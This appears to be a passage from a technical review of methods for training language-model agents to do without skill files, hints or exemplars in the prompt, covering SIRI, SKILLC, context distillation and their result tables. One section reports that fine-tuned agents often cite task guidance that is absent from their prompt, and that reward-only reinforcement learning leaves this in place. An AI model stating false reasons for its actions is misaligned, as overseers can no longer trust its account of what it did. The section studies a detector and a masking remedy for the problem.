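SIRI, a method from He and colleagues, trains the policy to take useful actions without skills in the prompt. In the final phase of training, after the agent has written and tested its own skills, SIRI selects tokens that the agent wrote with skills in the prompt, on tasks where those skills raised the average reward. It selects only tokens that belong to an action, not the reasoning before it.

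The update then raises the probability of these tokens given the prompt without skills. Each token has the weight

max(A, 0) / (average positive advantage of the selected tokens),

where A is the advantage of the action. An action with twice the average positive advantage therefore counts double, and one with a negative advantage counts for nothing. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues alongside the copying.

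SIRI deliberately samples with help and updates without it. The same mismatch lowered Liao and colleagues' scores, but SIRI limits it to selected actions. Leaving out the reasoning may also help, since an agent is most likely to mention its skills there.

The next table compares SIRI and SKILLC with other methods, all using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested without skills. SIRI builds on GiGPO, a version of GRPO that also compares different actions taken from the same situation.

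| Success without skills (%) | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no skills in training | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, no skills in training | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| SKILL0, skills withdrawn on a schedule | 85.9 | 70.9 |
| SKILLC | 90.6 | 74.0 |
| SIRI | 93.0 | 81.3 |

SKILLC scored 13 points higher than GRPO in ALFWorld but only matched GiGPO, which never used skills. GiGPO's better algorithm for assigning credit to individual actions helped as much there as SKILLC's skills and paired rollouts combined. SIRI improved on GiGPO by 2.2 points in ALFWorld and 8.5 in WebShop, and by 0.8 and 7.7 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

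The WebShop ablations by He and colleagues remove whole phases of training, so they don't show how much the choice of tokens contributed. In the final phase, reinforcement learning continued alongside the copying and may have caused some of the rise in success without skills.

### Distillation from a model that sees the examples

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. In *context distillation*, the teacher can be the same model with extra text in its prompt. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) reports that Snell and colleagues used this in 2022 to make models keep behaviour learned from instructions, examples or scratchpads after that text was removed. The finished model then no longer has to process the extra text on every call, as *On-Policy Context Distillation for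 Language Models* (2026) explains.

Earlier versions usually trained the student on responses written by the teacher. In the *on-policy* form, the student writes the responses:

1. The student answers the bare question.
2. The teacher, with the help in its prompt, goes through that answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. It writes nothing itself.
3. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

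With an exemplar e as the help, the loss is the average over the response's tokens of

KL( π_teacher(· | e, q, earlier tokens) ‖ π_student(· | q, earlier tokens) ).

In Sharma's Countdown task, for example, a student might assign a 5% probability to trying again after a wrong guess, while a teacher that has seen the exemplar assigns 60%. The update would raise the student's probability, so the student learns to try again on the prompt people will use. Because the loss needs no reward, the student gets a training signal even when every answer is wrong.

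Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, show that one form of this training is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward

log π(τ | q, help) − log π(τ | q).

Reliance is how much more probable a response is with help than without it. Distillation rewards unaided responses that help would make more probable, while HiLL penalizes hints whose successful responses have high reliance. The two aims are compatible because HiLL favours hints that the model hardly needs, and distillation raises the unaided probability of the responses that help makes more likely, until the difference disappears.

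Shenfeld and colleagues used demonstrations as hints: each one answered the question at hand. On a set of tool-use tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% with one. They inspected 50 of the responses produced with a demonstration and found valid reasoning in all of them, so the teacher (the model with the demonstration) wasn't simply copying the answer.

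### A test with solved examples

Ichihara and colleagues tested distillation with actual examples. For each training question, the teacher saw a different solved problem, with a note that it was not a hint. The student saw only the question. In the comparison method, the teacher saw the solution to the question itself. The table gives averages over three mathematics competitions, with only the question in the test prompt.

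| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.9 | 18.7 | 20.4 |
| Teacher saw the question's own solution | 40.5 | 23.1 | 31.1 |
| Teacher saw a solved example | 41.2 | 26.1 | 41.4 |

Exemplars worked at least as well as the question's own solution at every model size, and the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy doubled. The smallest model's result is harder to interpret because its teacher also used Qwen3's separate reasoning mode, which the student didn't. Its score improved even when the teacher saw no solution.

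For the 4-billion-parameter model, the teacher and the student used the same mode. Ichihara and colleagues varied what this teacher saw:

| Teacher's extra text | Average accuracy of the 4B student (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 |
| Only the answer to the question | 15.3 |
| One trivial exemplar (1 + 1) | 4.3 |
| Physics exemplars | 15.9 |
| Varying mathematics exemplars | 26.1 |
| One mathematics exemplar throughout | 28.5 |
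| The same exemplar with an error | 29.6 |

A single exemplar was enough, and an error that changed the exemplar's final answer did no visible harm. This suggests that the student learned a way of working from the teacher rather than facts from the exemplar. The result also shows that a variety of exemplars isn't always necessary, at least when the exemplar never appears in the student's prompt.

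The 0.8% in the top row is puzzling because a teacher with the same prompt as the student should start with the same probabilities, which leaves nothing to correct. Something else in the set-up, perhaps the wording of the teacher's prompt, must have damaged the model. Good exemplars may therefore have helped partly by preventing this damage. But they also raised the score well above the untrained model's 18.7%, so preventing damage can't explain the whole benefit.

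The study ran training once per condition and did not include a reinforcement learning comparison. It also did not test the trained students with exemplars, so the effect of removing exemplars is unknown. The larger students had their reasoning mode turned off, and the 8-billion-parameter model's answers grew longer, so some of its gain may have come from reasoning it could already do.

Other solved problems may be less useful to a teacher. Ichihara and colleagues cite *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* as finding that replacing lessons drawn from earlier problem attempts with the raw attempts can lower mathematics accuracy. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) also found that changing which of the student's own responses it trained on could reverse the effect, even with the teacher's reference material kept fixed.

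### Why a good teacher can be a poor guide

A teacher that always succeeds may have nothing to teach the student. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a simple game. The student writes a row of heads and tails, and the row is correct only if every entry is the same. A student that chooses at random gets a row of ten right about 0.2% of the time. The teacher is given the student's last entry and writes it in every position, so it always succeeds.

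At each position, the student can't tell whether the hidden result is heads or tails. Averaged over many rows, the teacher chooses heads half the time and tails half the time. The student already does the same, so distillation changes nothing. But the student could win every time by repeating its own first entry, a strategy that reinforcement learning could find from the rare successes.

In practice, a teacher model with the solution in its prompt can also suppress useful habits. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews evidence that such a teacher gives less probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often begin a check or a change of approach. Models that already reason at length have lost up to 17% of their accuracy, in relative terms, after this kind of training.

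Robert and Qader also describe a loss of variety. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, distillation raised the success rate of single attempts from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. Ichihara and colleagues saw performance deteriorate in longer runs with exemplars too, though an exemplar might be safer than a solution because it doesn't reveal the answer.

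For agents, distillation seems to need a reward alongside it. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, on-policy self-distillation alone reached 32.8% in ALFWorld and 2.3% in WebShop, far below GRPO. Combining the two methods gave 80.4% and 76.5%, 2.8 and 10.4 points above GRPO alone.

### References to missing help

Copying whole responses can also teach a model to mention help that it no longer has. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* measured how often models do this after supervised fine-tuning. Agents attempted tasks with a skill file, and some successful attempts included remarks such as "According to the task guidance, I need to create it." The researchers then fine-tuned the same models on the successful attempts, either keeping the skill text in the training prompts or removing it.

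The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B, always tested without the skill text. The number in brackets is the percentage of test attempts that referred to guidance missing from the prompt. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of grid puzzles.

| Success, with missing references in brackets (%) | ALFWorld | WebShop | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 39.4 (1.5) | 6.8 (0.6) | 2.0 (0) |
| Skill text kept in training | 76.3 (1.8) | 35.4 (1.4) | 5.3 (0) |
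| Skill text removed | 83.9 (16.1) | 39.2 (46.0) | 13.3 (15.8) |
| Skill text removed, references masked | 85.0 (4.4) | 41.6 (3.4) | 16.8 (1.3) |

Removing the skill text from the training prompts raised success by 3.8 to 8.0 points across two model sizes and three tasks. The models trained with and without the text learned from the same successful attempts, so the comparison clearly shows that training on the prompt the model will see later helps, at least in supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, the gain grew to between 11.0 and 28.8 points.

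But removing the text also caused the model to refer to the missing skill in 12.2% to 46.0% of test attempts. An agent that cites an instruction nobody gave it is harder to check, because its stated reason for acting is false. Asking the model not to mention the skill in its training attempts increased these references. On 1,000 ALFWorld tasks, the share of attempts containing them rose from 38.9% to 51.9%, partly because the model began to mention the request itself.

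Before fine-tuning, the remedy uses a detector to find sentences that refer to the skill text. For each sentence, the detector measures how much more probable the words are with the skill text than without it. A large increase isn't enough to identify a reference, since the skill text also makes ordinary good plans more probable. The detector therefore also uses the model's internal representation of the sentence, which helps to separate "I should open the container" from "According to the guide, I should open the container". It learns the difference from examples labelled by a larger model.

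Fine-tuning then *masks* the selected sentences. The model still reads them, but the loss doesn't train it to write them. Masking cut missing references by 72.5% to 94.6% without a statistically detectable change in task success. For the smaller model, it affected at most 1.21% of the training tokens. Masking a similar share of randomly chosen sentences did not reduce these references in WebShop, where the rate was 49.4%.

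Later reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem by itself. After 60 GRPO updates without the skill, the models trained on unmasked text still produced references at 69% to 86% of the earlier rate. The reward depends only on completing the task, so a successful attempt earns full credit even if it cites a guide that doesn't exist.

Some forms of copying don't have this effect. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that leaked references to the teacher's extra information did not increase during training in a student's attempts on TauBench, a tool-use benchmark.

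### What the methods cost and require

The methods differ in what a developer has to supply. In the table, "paired rollouts" means attempts at the same task, some with help and some without, in the same update.

| Method | Help tested | Reference solutions | Second model | Paired rollouts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiLL | Hints | For every question that gets a hint | Writes the hints | No | 2.6 to 3.8 times GRPO per step |
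| SKILLC | Skill files | No | No | Yes | 1.2 to 1.3 times GRPO per step |
| SIRI | Skills the agent wrote | No | No | Yes | – |
| Distillation with exemplars | Exemplars | For the exemplars only | No, a frozen copy of the student | No | About 1.8 times GRPO per step |
| Fine-tuning with masking | Skill files | No | Labels examples for the detector | No | 1.25 hours, against 5.65 for GRPO |

The distillation figure, from Robert and Qader's review, is for the version in which the teacher sees the question's own solution. A distillation step took 20.6 seconds, compared with 11.2 for GRPO, but the student writes one response of up to 1,024 tokens, while GRPO samples eight much longer ones. The version with exemplars should take about as long per step.

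The fine-tuning times are for Qwen3.5-4B in ALFWorld and exclude data processing. GRPO took longer but reached 92.0% success with no missing references, compared with 85.0% success for fine-tuning with masking. Fine-tuning followed by GRPO gave the best result, 96.4% success in 5.9 hours, so fine-tuning was most useful as preparation for reinforcement learning without the skill.

Only distillation has been tested with solved examples, and that test didn't use reinforcement learning. The other ideas would be easy to adapt. A developer could use HiLL's reward to score each exemplar in a bank, without needing a hint writer or a reference solution for the new question. SKILLC's credit calculation would work unchanged on groups where half the rollouts have an exemplar.
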